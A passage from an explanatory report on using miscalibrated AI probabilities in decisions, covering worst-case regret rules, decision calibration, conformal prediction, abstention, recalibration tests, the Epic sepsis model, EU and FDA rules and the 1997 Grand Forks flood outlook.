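The one exception, which Manski shows, is that a user willing to randomise can reduce the worst-case regret by acting with a probability equal to the share of the band above the threshold. At a stated 100%, that share is one fifth. If the true frequency is 95%, acting on a random fifth of such statements loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units on average. If it is 100%, not acting on the rest forgoes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units. Either loss is smaller than the 1 unit that the user risks by never acting. A company might accept random choices over a long series of similar decisions, but a doctor would find it hard to explain such a choice to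 a patient.

These rules concern average payoffs, so a limit on severe losses needs a separate check. If the system's probabilities can be off by up to 5 percentage points, a user who accepts at most a 10% chance of a severe loss per action can act when the stated probability is at least 95%. A user who accepts at most a 1% chance can't act on this system's probabilities, however large the potential gain, because even a stated 100% could mean a true probability of 95%.

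### Rothblum and Yona's adjusted thresholds

In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) look for the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret over all systems with a given calibration error. They measure regret against the best single threshold in hindsight. They define a system as having a maximum calibration error of α if, for every probability it states, the fraction of statements given that probability that are true is within α of that probability.

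The best threshold is t itself as long as t is between α and 1 − α. Between 1 − α and 1 − α/2, it rises to 2t − (1 − α), and above that the user should never act. With α = 0.05 and t = 0.96, the adjusted threshold is

2 × 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.97

and from t = 0.975 upwards no stated probability is high enough. These are the same answers as the midpoint rule gives.

A threshold for blocking risky commands must instead be lowered to allow for error. If risk estimates can be off by up to 5 percentage points, a guardrail meant to block any command with a risk above 1% would have to block every command, because even one estimated at 0% could have a true risk of 5%.

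A user who knows only that the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most α = 0.05 has to be even more careful, because the ECE is an average and errors on some statements can be larger. For any t above 1 − α, the adjusted threshold is αt/(1 − t), which reaches 100% when t is only about 95.2%.

Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. The cautious thresholds improved decisions when they trained the risk model on few patients, but when they trained it on more, assuming a large error greatly reduced net benefit. The adjustment helped most after a shift to patients who had been short of oxygen. The model was much less well calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better without the model. Assuming an ECE of 0.2 effectively removed that harm.

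Adjusting for the maximum error often made decisions worse. The model's largest errors were at high risks, where there were few patients, but the adjustment also overrode its useful predictions at low risks.

Knowing how a system's probabilities are wrong is also more useful than knowing only how large the errors can be. The example system with doubled log-odds is off by at most about 15 percentage points, and a user who knew only that figure would never act at thresholds above 92.5%. If the user also knew that the log-odds were doubled, they could act at a 99% threshold whenever the system stated a probability above 99.99%.

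### Responding to the worst plausible reality

An error band allows every stated probability to be wrong in the harmful direction at once, which a calibration guarantee often rules out. For example, if the share of true statements among those rated between 80% and 100% matches their average rating, the system can overrate some of them only if it underrates others.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out how cautious a user has to be with such a partial guarantee. They express the guarantee as a list of tests, each with a weighting function h, that the system has passed:

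average of h(p) × (y − p) = 0

Here y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The user doesn't know the true frequency q(p) behind each stated p, but can consider every function q consistent with the guarantee, meaning every q that would pass the same tests. The user then chooses the policy whose lowest average payoff across these functions is highest. In practice, the user calculates a worst-case frequency for each stated probability and acts as if that frequency were correct.

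If a system is fully calibrated, the true probability q(p) always equals the stated probability p, so the user trusts the system. If nothing is guaranteed about its calibration, the user ignores it and takes the safe option. An intermediate case is a system whose probabilities are right on average within each of several ranges. If the average in the range from 80% to 100% is 92%, the best policy is to read every probability in that range as 92%. A user who needs 95% confidence to act should then not act even on a stated 99%, while one who needs 90% should act even on a stated 81%. A robust policy can therefore call for acting when the stated probability alone would not justify it.

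### Why decision calibration is enough

Decision calibration requires probabilities to be correct on average only within each group of statements that lead to the same action. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a form of credibility, because the prediction is unbiased whichever action the user takes in response. If the user's only choice is whether to act, an evaluator has to check just two averages, one for probabilities above the threshold for acting and one for those below it.

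Suppose a user with a threshold of 80% sees 50 statements rated at 81% and 50 rated at 91%. Decision calibration guarantees that 86 of the 100 are true, but not how many of those 86 are in each group.

| True frequency behind 81% | True frequency behind 91% | Payoff from acting on all 100 | Payoff from acting only on those at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 91% | 30 | 27.5 |
| 72% | 100% | 30 | 50 |
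| 100% | 72% | 30 | −20 |

The payoff from trusting the system is 30 in every row, because it depends only on how many of the 100 statements are true. No other policy can guarantee more than 30, because the probabilities might all be exactly right, and then trusting them is the best policy. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any number of actions and show that further calibration tests don't change the conclusion. A user who skips the statements at 81% might earn as much as 50 but could also lose 20.

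This user can also learn from decision calibration that 14% of their actions will fail, but not which ones. It gives no information to a user with a threshold of 90%, who acts only on the statements at 91%. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a developer can make one system decision-calibrated for several users at once, but the developer has to know their payoffs. The condition is also stricter than some users need. The example system isn't decision-calibrated at a threshold of 50%, since it overstates the average above that threshold, yet it never causes a wrong decision there.

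Real systems meet the condition only approximately. Tang and colleagues show that if each group's error, weighted by the group's share of all cases, is at most ε, then swap regret is at most 2 × (number of actions) × ε × (sensitivity of the payoff to the outcome). With two actions, ε = 0.01 and payoffs that differ by up to 100 units depending on whether the claim is true, swap regret is at most 4 units per decision.

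### What robustness cost in two experiments

Kiyani and colleagues compared their robust policy with simply trusting the forecast on two datasets. In one, a bike-sharing company used a forecast of the day's riders to choose among three levels of capacity. In the other, an investor used a forecast of Californian house values to choose among three levels of investment. Small neural networks produced the forecasts, which were numbers between 0 and 1, not probabilities of truth. Training made the networks' errors uncorrelated with their forecasts, a weaker guarantee than decision calibration.

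The researchers first tested both policies on ordinary data. They then altered the outcomes in the way that would hurt one policy or the other most while keeping the guarantee intact.

| Average payoff | Bikes: trusting | Bikes: robust | Housing: trusting | Housing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distribution shift | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
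| Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Without a shift, the robust policy's payoff was about 2% lower than the trusting policy's for bikes and 4% lower for housing. In the trusting policy's worst case, the robust policy's payoff was about 5% higher for bikes and 7% higher for housing. If these were the only two possibilities, the robust policy would have the higher average payoff only if the worst case had a probability above 37% for bikes or 45% for housing. Few users would expect the worst case that often, so the main reason to use the robust policy here is to protect against it, with only a small loss in payoff if there is no shift.

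### Prediction sets

A user who cares about severe losses may not need a probability. Simeone shows that a user needs probabilities to maximise their average payoff, but not to maximise value-at-risk, which is the payoff they can count on with, say, 99% probability. For that goal, they can do as well with a prediction set as with probabilities. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with at least the chosen probability. For a true-or-false statement, it contains "true", "false" or both. The user takes the action with the best worst-case payoff over the answers in the set, so they take a risky action only if the set contains "true" alone.

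Conformal prediction builds sets of possible answers from any system's probabilities, however badly calibrated. In a simple version for 99% coverage, an evaluator collects 999 statements with known answers and records the probability the system gave to each right answer. If the tenth-lowest of these probabilities is 3%, the set for a new statement includes every answer to which the system gives at least 3%. A statement rated 98% likely to be true gets the set "true", because "false" has only 2%, while a statement rated 95% likely to be true gets both answers.

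The method doesn't assume that the system's stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose the example system gave every statement a probability of either 99.9% or 0.1%, and its preferred answer was right 97% of the time. With a large sample, a 99% guarantee would force every set to contain both answers, so the user would never act, while a 95% guarantee would allow sets with a single answer.

The same four researchers tested this approach in an earlier paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025). They designed prediction sets around the user's payoffs and applied them to chest X-rays, where the choices were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. A policy that maximised the average payoff, using a decision-calibrated model, chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The cautious policy based on the sets, with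 98% coverage, did so for under 10%, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower. For film recommendations, with 95% coverage, the cautious policy made 75% fewer bad recommendations, but its average payoff was 15% lower.

The X-ray result depends on the payoffs. Doing nothing was worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further tests were worth 4 and 8. If every patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, testing has the higher average payoff only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. A hospital would probably want to test at a much lower probability. If a missed case counted as −50 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 9%. Some of the apparent need for caution may therefore come from a payoff table that understates the harm of a missed case.

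### What the coverage guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the new case and the test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. So does an agent that searches for the plan with the lowest estimated risk, because the plan it picks is not a typical case.

Coverage is also an average over all cases. A system can reach 99% coverage if its sets are always right for 98% of statements and right half the time for the other 2%. If a user acts only on statements in that 2%, half of their actions could fail without violating the guarantee. Guarantees for each action would prevent this, but Kiyani and colleagues leave them to future work.

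A prediction set also leaves out how likely each answer is, which is why *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* connects it to worst-case choice. Value-at-risk ignores how bad the losses are in cases outside the set. Two actions that each fail 1% of the time look the same at the 99% level, even if one loses 100 units when it fails and the other loses 10,000. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead proposes choosing the action with the smallest average loss in the cases outside the set. This suits users who care about the size of a disaster as well as its probability.

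### What abstention costs

When a system can't support a decision, it can abstain, as LawZero's does when it returns "no prediction", but someone still has to decide what to do. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of a family doctor who refers a puzzling patient to a specialist. The referral avoids a possibly catastrophic mistake but almost certainly uses extra time and resources. Simeone therefore treats abstention as an action with its own payoff or that of whatever decision follows it.

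Suppose the user gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 4 by acting on a false one, and a specialist who is always right charges 0.2 units. Referring a statement with a true probability of q yields an expected q − 0.2 units. This is better than doing nothing when q is above 20%, and better than acting when q is below 95%. If the specialist charges 0.5, the range for referral shrinks to between 50% and 87.5%, and at 0.8 or more it disappears.

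An overconfident system leads users to refer too few claims. In the example system, a true probability of 95% corresponds to a stated probability of 99.7%. A user who takes the stated probabilities at face value would act on claims with stated probabilities between 95% and 99.7%, all of which they should refer.

The fallback may also be worse than it was before the system was introduced. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians first treated some patients without AI. One group then saw all of the AI's predictions. For the second group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed a message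 saying that it deferred to the clinician. The results are for the diagnoses with predictions withheld from the second group.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was, and missing a treatment may do more harm in this condition than giving an unneeded one. A developer who assumes that people decide as well when the AI abstains as they do without AI can therefore overestimate how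 safe abstention is. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the others, so experience may help.

This experiment used an almost ideal abstention rule, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. Language models are much worse at choosing when to abstain. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave them psychiatric cases and told them they could decline to diagnose. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose. Mistral-3.1-24B did so less often, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. In general, models that diagnosed fewer of the incomplete cases also declined more of the cases with enough information.

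### The case against too much caution

The benefits that a cautious rule gives up are easy to overlook, because nobody reports a useful action that wasn't taken. Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 4 by acting on a false one, so their threshold is 80%. The system assigns a statement 84%, which is exactly right, but the user allows for an error of 5 points and applies the maximin rule. They reject every such statement because its probability could be as low as 79%, and they forgo an average of 0.84 − 0.16 × 4 = 0.20 units each time. Over a thousand statements, that adds up to 200 units, as much as they would lose by acting on 50 false ones.

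Several people can also each add a safety margin for the same error. Say a system rates a statement at 94%. The developer subtracts 5 points, the company running the software subtracts another 5, and the user, who sees 84%, acts only at 85% or above. Each precaution is reasonable alone, but together they stop the user from acting. Even if the original 94% was 5 points too high, acting would have gained 0.89 − 0.11 × 4 = 0.45 units on average. Anyone who adds a margin therefore needs to know whether the number already includes one.

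Maximin is especially hard to defend when the user knows very little. If the true frequency could be anything from 0% to 100%, maximin rules out every action that could lose anything, however small the loss and however large the possible gain. Minimax regret allows such an action if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Minimax regret is therefore the better default when the user could recover from the loss, but a user who could not survive it has good reason to use maximin and miss some gains.

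More knowledge can reduce the need for caution even without a better model. Dominitz and Manski calculated the worst-case regret of several deliberately wrong prediction models for a population with four levels of a risk factor. The regret was often large when any pattern of risk was possible, but with well-chosen thresholds it was often close to zero when they assumed only that risk never falls as the factor rises.

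## Testing and correcting the probabilities

An organisation can test a system on cases from its own work to find out how the system's probabilities are wrong. It can then often correct much of the error without changing the system.

### Plotting stated probability against frequency

The organisation first collects statements that are similar to those it will rely on and that it can confirm as true or false. A random sample of its own past questions is best, because a system can be calibrated for one organisation's questions but not for another's. The developer must not have used the answers in training, or the test may measure what the system has memorised.

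The next step is to draw a calibration plot, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of true statements on the vertical axis. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Of the 100 statements in the first section, 25% of those given a probability of 10% were true, as were 50% of those given 50% and 75% of those given 90%. The line through these points is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. If a system overestimates at every stated probability, the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

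Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to estimate only the slope and intercept on the log-odds scale. But a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 don't guarantee that the curve follows the diagonal, because errors in different parts of the scale can cancel out when a straight line is fitted.

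### Fitting a correction

There are three common ways to turn the plot into a correction. Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by one number, the temperature. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a straight line:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is zero. Software chooses the a and b that give the lowest logarithmic loss on the test cases. For the 100 statements, the stated log-odds are −2.20, 0 and 2.20, and the log-odds of the observed frequencies are −1.10, 0 and 1.10. The line through these points has a = 0 and b = 1.10/2.20 = 0.5, so the fit recovers the factor of one half, and the temperature is 1/b = 2.

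With only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.27 to 0.73, so a stated 99% could mean anything from 78% to 97%. With 10,000 statements in the same proportions, that range would shrink to between 90% and 92%. But none of these statements had a stated probability above 90%, so even the narrower range depends on the line staying straight between 90% and 99%.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one, so the correction doesn't have to follow a straight line. Suppose the test includes 20 statements at each of 70%, 80% and 90%, of which 14, 13 and 15 are true. The observed shares are 70%, 65% and 75%, so the first two are in the wrong order. The method merges those two groups and gives both 27/40, or 67.5%.

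This flexibility is risky at the ends of the scale. If all the statements rated at 99.9% in a small sample happen to be true, isotonic regression changes 99.9% to 100%. With the example system, this would happen in about a fifth of samples with 50 such statements.

### Correcting for one decision

A straight line fitted to all the data can still be wrong at the threshold where a user decides. Mishra and colleagues propose giving more weight to cases whose observed risk is close to that threshold. They tested this on the 538 Black men for whom the American cardiovascular calculator overestimated risk. Ordinary logistic scaling didn't improve the calculator's standardised net benefit, which was 0.175 before and 0.165 after, allowing for the bias from fitting and testing on the same men. The weighted version raised it to 0.295, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure (0.01 to 0.58) overlaps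 heavily with the ordinary version's.

Their simulations give clearer evidence. When the model underestimated risk near the threshold and overestimated it elsewhere, weighting raised the standardised net benefit from 0.455 to 0.503 with 5,000 cases available for the fit, but made no difference with 500.

The weighted correction gives up accuracy away from the threshold, so it suits a hospital with one treatment decision better than a developer whose users have different thresholds. Mishra and colleagues also advise against recalibrating automatically, because miscalibration can be a sign of a problem that someone could fix directly, such as faulty measurement.

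### A test on police crash reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on questions about 195,857 crash reports by Texas police officers, such as whether the officer's account states that a driver fell asleep. Three people answered some of the same questions for 400 reports, giving 2,416 usable answers. Jev's probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so Rafe and Das chose the 400 reports to cover the whole range and weighted the answers to represent all the reports.

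Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023. The answer was "yes" only 2.7% of the time, so a system that always said 0% would have done almost as well, with an ECE of 0.027. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, so adding up its probabilities to count crashes would have overcounted them by almost 80%.

The fitted line had an intercept of −0.82 and a slope of 1.63, so Jev's probabilities were too high in general but not extreme enough, unlike those of the example system. The correction lowers a stated 50% to about 31% and raises a stated 90% to about 94%. Rafe and Das repeatedly fitted the correction on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Logistic scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the ECE to 0.007. The labelling took each person about 3.4 hours at the typical speed.

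Two general-purpose language models answered the same questions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | F1 score | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.023 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

The most accurate model had the worst calibration, and the best-calibrated one had the lowest F1 score. Buyers have to test a model's calibration, because they can't infer it from accuracy.

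### Poor discrimination and new settings

The three corrections don't change how the statements rank by probability, except that isotonic regression can create ties, so they can't make a system better at separating true statements from false ones. When Jev flagged a report as describing wrong-way driving, it was right only 42% of the time. A separate correction for this question reduced its ECE from 0.046 to 0.010, but people would still have had to read 72% of the flagged reports to ensure that 90% of those accepted unread were right. Changing the threshold for flagging didn't help either.

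A correction can also stop working when the cases change. Suppose an organisation fits the correction to a set of statements that are half true, then uses it on a subject where only 10% are true. Statements with a corrected probability of 75% will then be true only 25% of the time. If the organisation knows the new base rate and the evidence is as strong as before, it can shift all the log-odds to match. Otherwise it needs new test cases. Rafe and Das expect their own correction to fail in places where the events are more or less common than in Texas.

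### The Epic sepsis model

A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has shown American hospitals how much a new setting can matter. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US heart and lung institute that supported the study, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

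Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Recalibration would not have closed that gap, because the gap was in discrimination.

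Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the model's second version was trained on a different definition, the international Sepsis-3 consensus. The way of counting also matters. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many tests of such models judge them patient by patient, although the models keep making new predictions for each patient. An organisation therefore has to test the same statement it will act on, in the same form it will use when asking the system.

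Epic released the second version in 2022 and lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

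| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere, but a hospital that copied its threshold from another could get very different results. The scores also can't be read as percentages. Emory flagged only patients who scored at least 37, yet just 25% of those flagged had sepsis. The table counts each hospital visit once, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in each system, because those patients met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first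 version.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A calibration plot can look perfect even though the system is miscalibrated on every subject. Suppose it rates 50 medical and 50 legal statements at 80%. If 95% of the medical statements and 65% of the legal ones are true, the overall share is exactly 80%. A lawyer who gains 1 unit by acting on a true statement and loses 3 by acting on a false one should act only above 75%. The lawyer therefore acts on all the legal statements and loses an average of 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 = 0.40 units on each. A correction based only on the stated probability can't fix this, because it gives every statement rated 80% the same new probability.

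*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this problem. It requires a system to be calibrated within each of many groups, which can overlap, as well as overall. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, write the condition for every group and every range of stated probabilities as

|average of h × g × (y − p)| ≤ α × τ

Here h is 1 for statements in the group and 0 for others, g is 1 if the stated probability p is in the range and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Each group has its own scale τ, which is the square root of the average of h × p × (1 − p). For the legal statements, the average of h × g × (y − p) is 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.075. For the medical statements it is +0.075, so the overall average is zero.

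According to *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021), the number of cases needed to check many groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 roughly doubles it. A common, simpler version of the condition sets τ to 1 for every group, which allows large errors in small groups. With α = 0.001, the probabilities for a group that makes up 1% of all cases can be off by 10 percentage points. Tax and colleagues use a smaller τ for small groups, which tightens the limit.

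Tax and colleagues' method finds the groups itself. It trains decision trees on each case's features and the original model's probability to find combinations where that probability is too high or too low, then adjusts the log-odds there. Because an adjustment can create new errors elsewhere, the method repeats this with the corrected probabilities until the loss on separate test data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

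Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In direct comparisons, it did significantly better than logistic scaling for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it reduced the ECE for 86% and improved a measure of discrimination for 77%. It can improve discrimination because it uses information beyond the stated probability, so it can rank the cases differently. But Meta's models make over a million predictions a second, and few organisations that ask an AI system about legal or medical statements will have nearly as many outcomes to learn from.

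### How much data do extreme probabilities need?

High-stakes decisions depend on probabilities near 0% and 100%, where errors are rare and a test needs many cases to find them. Suppose an organisation checks n independent statements that the system rated at 99.9%, and all are true. If the real failure rate were u, the chance of this result would be (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of u for which that chance is 5%:

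(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u ≈ 3/n

To show that at most one statement in 1,000 is false, the organisation therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

| Reliability to support | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

All of these cases have to be statements that the system rated at 99.9%. If it gives that rating to one statement in 50, the organisation has to collect about 150,000 statements to find 3,000.

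A system that is exactly as reliable as it states will usually fail this test. If the statements it rates at 99.9% are true 99.9% of the time, it has only a 5% chance of making 3,000 of them without an error. A system with a true rate of 99.99% has a 74% chance. Showing that a system is badly overconfident is much easier. Among 200 statements that the example system rates at 99.9%, about six will be false, compared with the 0.2 expected if the rating were accurate.

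The cases also have to be independent. Thirty statements about the same report may all be wrong for the same reason, so 3,000 statements from 100 reports give much weaker evidence than 3,000 that each come from a different report. Rafe and Das allowed for this by treating each crash report and all its answers as one unit when they calculated their margins of error.

The answers used for testing must be more reliable than the system. If one answer in 200 is wrong, even a perfect system will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 cases. The people who labelled the crash reports agreed with each other 99.0% of the time, which is very good for human judgement but not good enough to test a claim of 99.9%.

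Some systems can't output very small probabilities. Jev rounds to whole percentages and never returned 0% in 2.4 million answers. It flagged a mention of pregnancy in 0.12% of reports, but its average probability for that question was 1.18%, mostly because it gave 1% to nearly every other report. A correction can lower that 1%, but it can't distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 if the system gives 1% for both.

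### Statements whose truth nobody learns

Some statements can't be checked in time, such as a claim that a treatment started today will prevent a disease in ten years. Others can never be checked, such as a claim that a patient would have recovered without treatment. An organisation can still check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%.

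The example system passes that check. It gives 99% to a statement that is 91% likely and 1% to its opposite, which is 9% likely, so the errors cancel and the total is 100%. But it fails a check with three options. If exactly one of three equally likely candidates will win an election, the true odds for each are 1 to 2. The system squares them to 1 to 4, so it gives each candidate 20%, for a total of 60%. Because the total is 40 points short of 100%, we can tell before the election that the three probabilities are wrong by at least 13 points on average.

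A system can pass such checks and still be miscalibrated. The forecaster who believed that a fair coin was biased gave consistent answers because it followed the rules of probability exactly.

Proxy questions, which resemble the real ones but have known answers, can reveal more. An organisation interested in ten-year outcomes could test the system on one-year outcomes, but it would have to assume that the errors are similar. Porcedda tested Jev on proxy questions whose correct probabilities followed from the questions themselves. A formula based on Jev's answers cut its average error from 24 to 12 percentage points on the questions with "True" and "False" as options, although Porcedda fitted and tested the formula on the same questions. Good results on such a test show that a system can calculate a probability from evidence it is given, but not that it can judge how strong the evidence for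 a new drug is.

Another approach is to compare a model with a stronger one. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) train a detector to estimate whether each piece of a small model's answer matches what a larger "expert" model would write. The scores can help pick out answers that need checking but, as the paper states, they don't guarantee that an answer is true. If both models have learned the same mistake, they will agree on it.

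When nobody can check a statement, a successful test on proxy questions with known answers supports an action only as far as those questions resemble the real ones. This is a weak basis for letting software act alone when a mistake would be severe.

### Monitoring and updates

Testing has to continue after the organisation starts using the system, because the cases can change. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment in Europe, where doctors began to transfer fewer embryos at a time and freeze more for later. Such changes can affect how well a model predicts success.

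A simple monitor takes statements with the same stated probability and counts the false ones. Of 300 statements rated at 99%, about three should be false. If the organisation investigates whenever it finds eight or more, a calibrated system will cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the share that are true has fallen to 91%, about 27 will be false and the count will almost certainly reach eight. If it has fallen only to 98%, about six will be false, twice the expected number, but the count will reach eight only about a quarter of the time. Detecting small changes reliably takes more cases or a longer wait.

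When outcomes arrive late, the organisation can watch for possible early warnings, such as changes in the questions or in how often the system gives extreme probabilities. This won't reveal evidence that has become less reliable but looks the same.

The system can also affect the outcomes used to monitor it. Sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and under the standard definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection only if doctors order both. The alerts could therefore make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing the alerts to doctors, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

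An update to the model can immediately invalidate both a fitted correction and one that a user has learned. Rafe and Das requested a fixed version of Jev and recorded the version number returned with every answer so they would notice a change. Before switching versions, an organisation can run the new one on its labelled cases and fit a new correction. It should also add fresh cases, because the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

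### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, and many medical devices. The systems must be "appropriately" accurate and perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and how the provider measured this. After release, providers must collect and analyse performance data, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so organisations need to check which date applies to their system.

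The Act doesn't set a maximum calibration error. Unless "appropriate" accuracy for a given use includes calibration, a provider could report high accuracy and still sell a system whose 99% estimates are right only 91% of the time. A buyer who needs reliable probabilities should therefore ask for calibration results at the relevant thresholds and write them into the contract.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which could let it recalibrate the software regularly. But American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.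 For exempt software, the hospital's own test may be the only independent check before doctors start using it.

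## Reporting probabilities to the people who decide

An organisation's tests may show that the claims its system rates 99% likely are true only 91% of the time, but this helps only if the people who decide know about it. Often they see only a number on a screen or in a report. They can misread even a well-calibrated number if they don't know what it refers to or how far off such numbers have been before.

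### The flood at Grand Forks

On 27 February 1997, the US National Weather Service issued an outlook for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The agency's timeline gives the predicted crest, the river's highest level, as 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet with normal precipitation. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet.

According to the North Dakota Department of Mineral Resources, the city began sandbagging on 3 April, and crews raised the dikes to 52 feet. FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) gives this as 49 feet plus a 3-foot safety margin. Levees failed on 18 April, and the river crested at 54.35 feet four days later. About 90% of the 52,500 residents evacuated, and the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes.

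The outlook came without a margin of error. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* summarises an analysis by Roger Pielke, who found that past outlooks had been uncertain by about 10%, or 4.9 feet for a height of 49 feet. Some local officials guessed the margin themselves, at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. Others took the outlook's two figures as a minimum and a maximum, and the local newspaper called 49 feet the maximum.

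The river had roughly an even chance of exceeding 49 feet, but many people read that figure as a maximum. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its review of the disaster, reports that the river reached or passed the higher figure in 6 of 12 years with outlooks. Before 1997, it had done so in 5 of 11, so the forecasters' number was reasonably well calibrated as a median.

If we treat the 10% as a standard deviation and assume normally distributed errors, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27%. To limit the chance of overtopping to 5%, the dikes would have had to be about 57 feet high. The city might have decided that it couldn't build them that high and bought more flood insurance or planned an earlier evacuation instead, but it needed to know the margin of error to make that choice.

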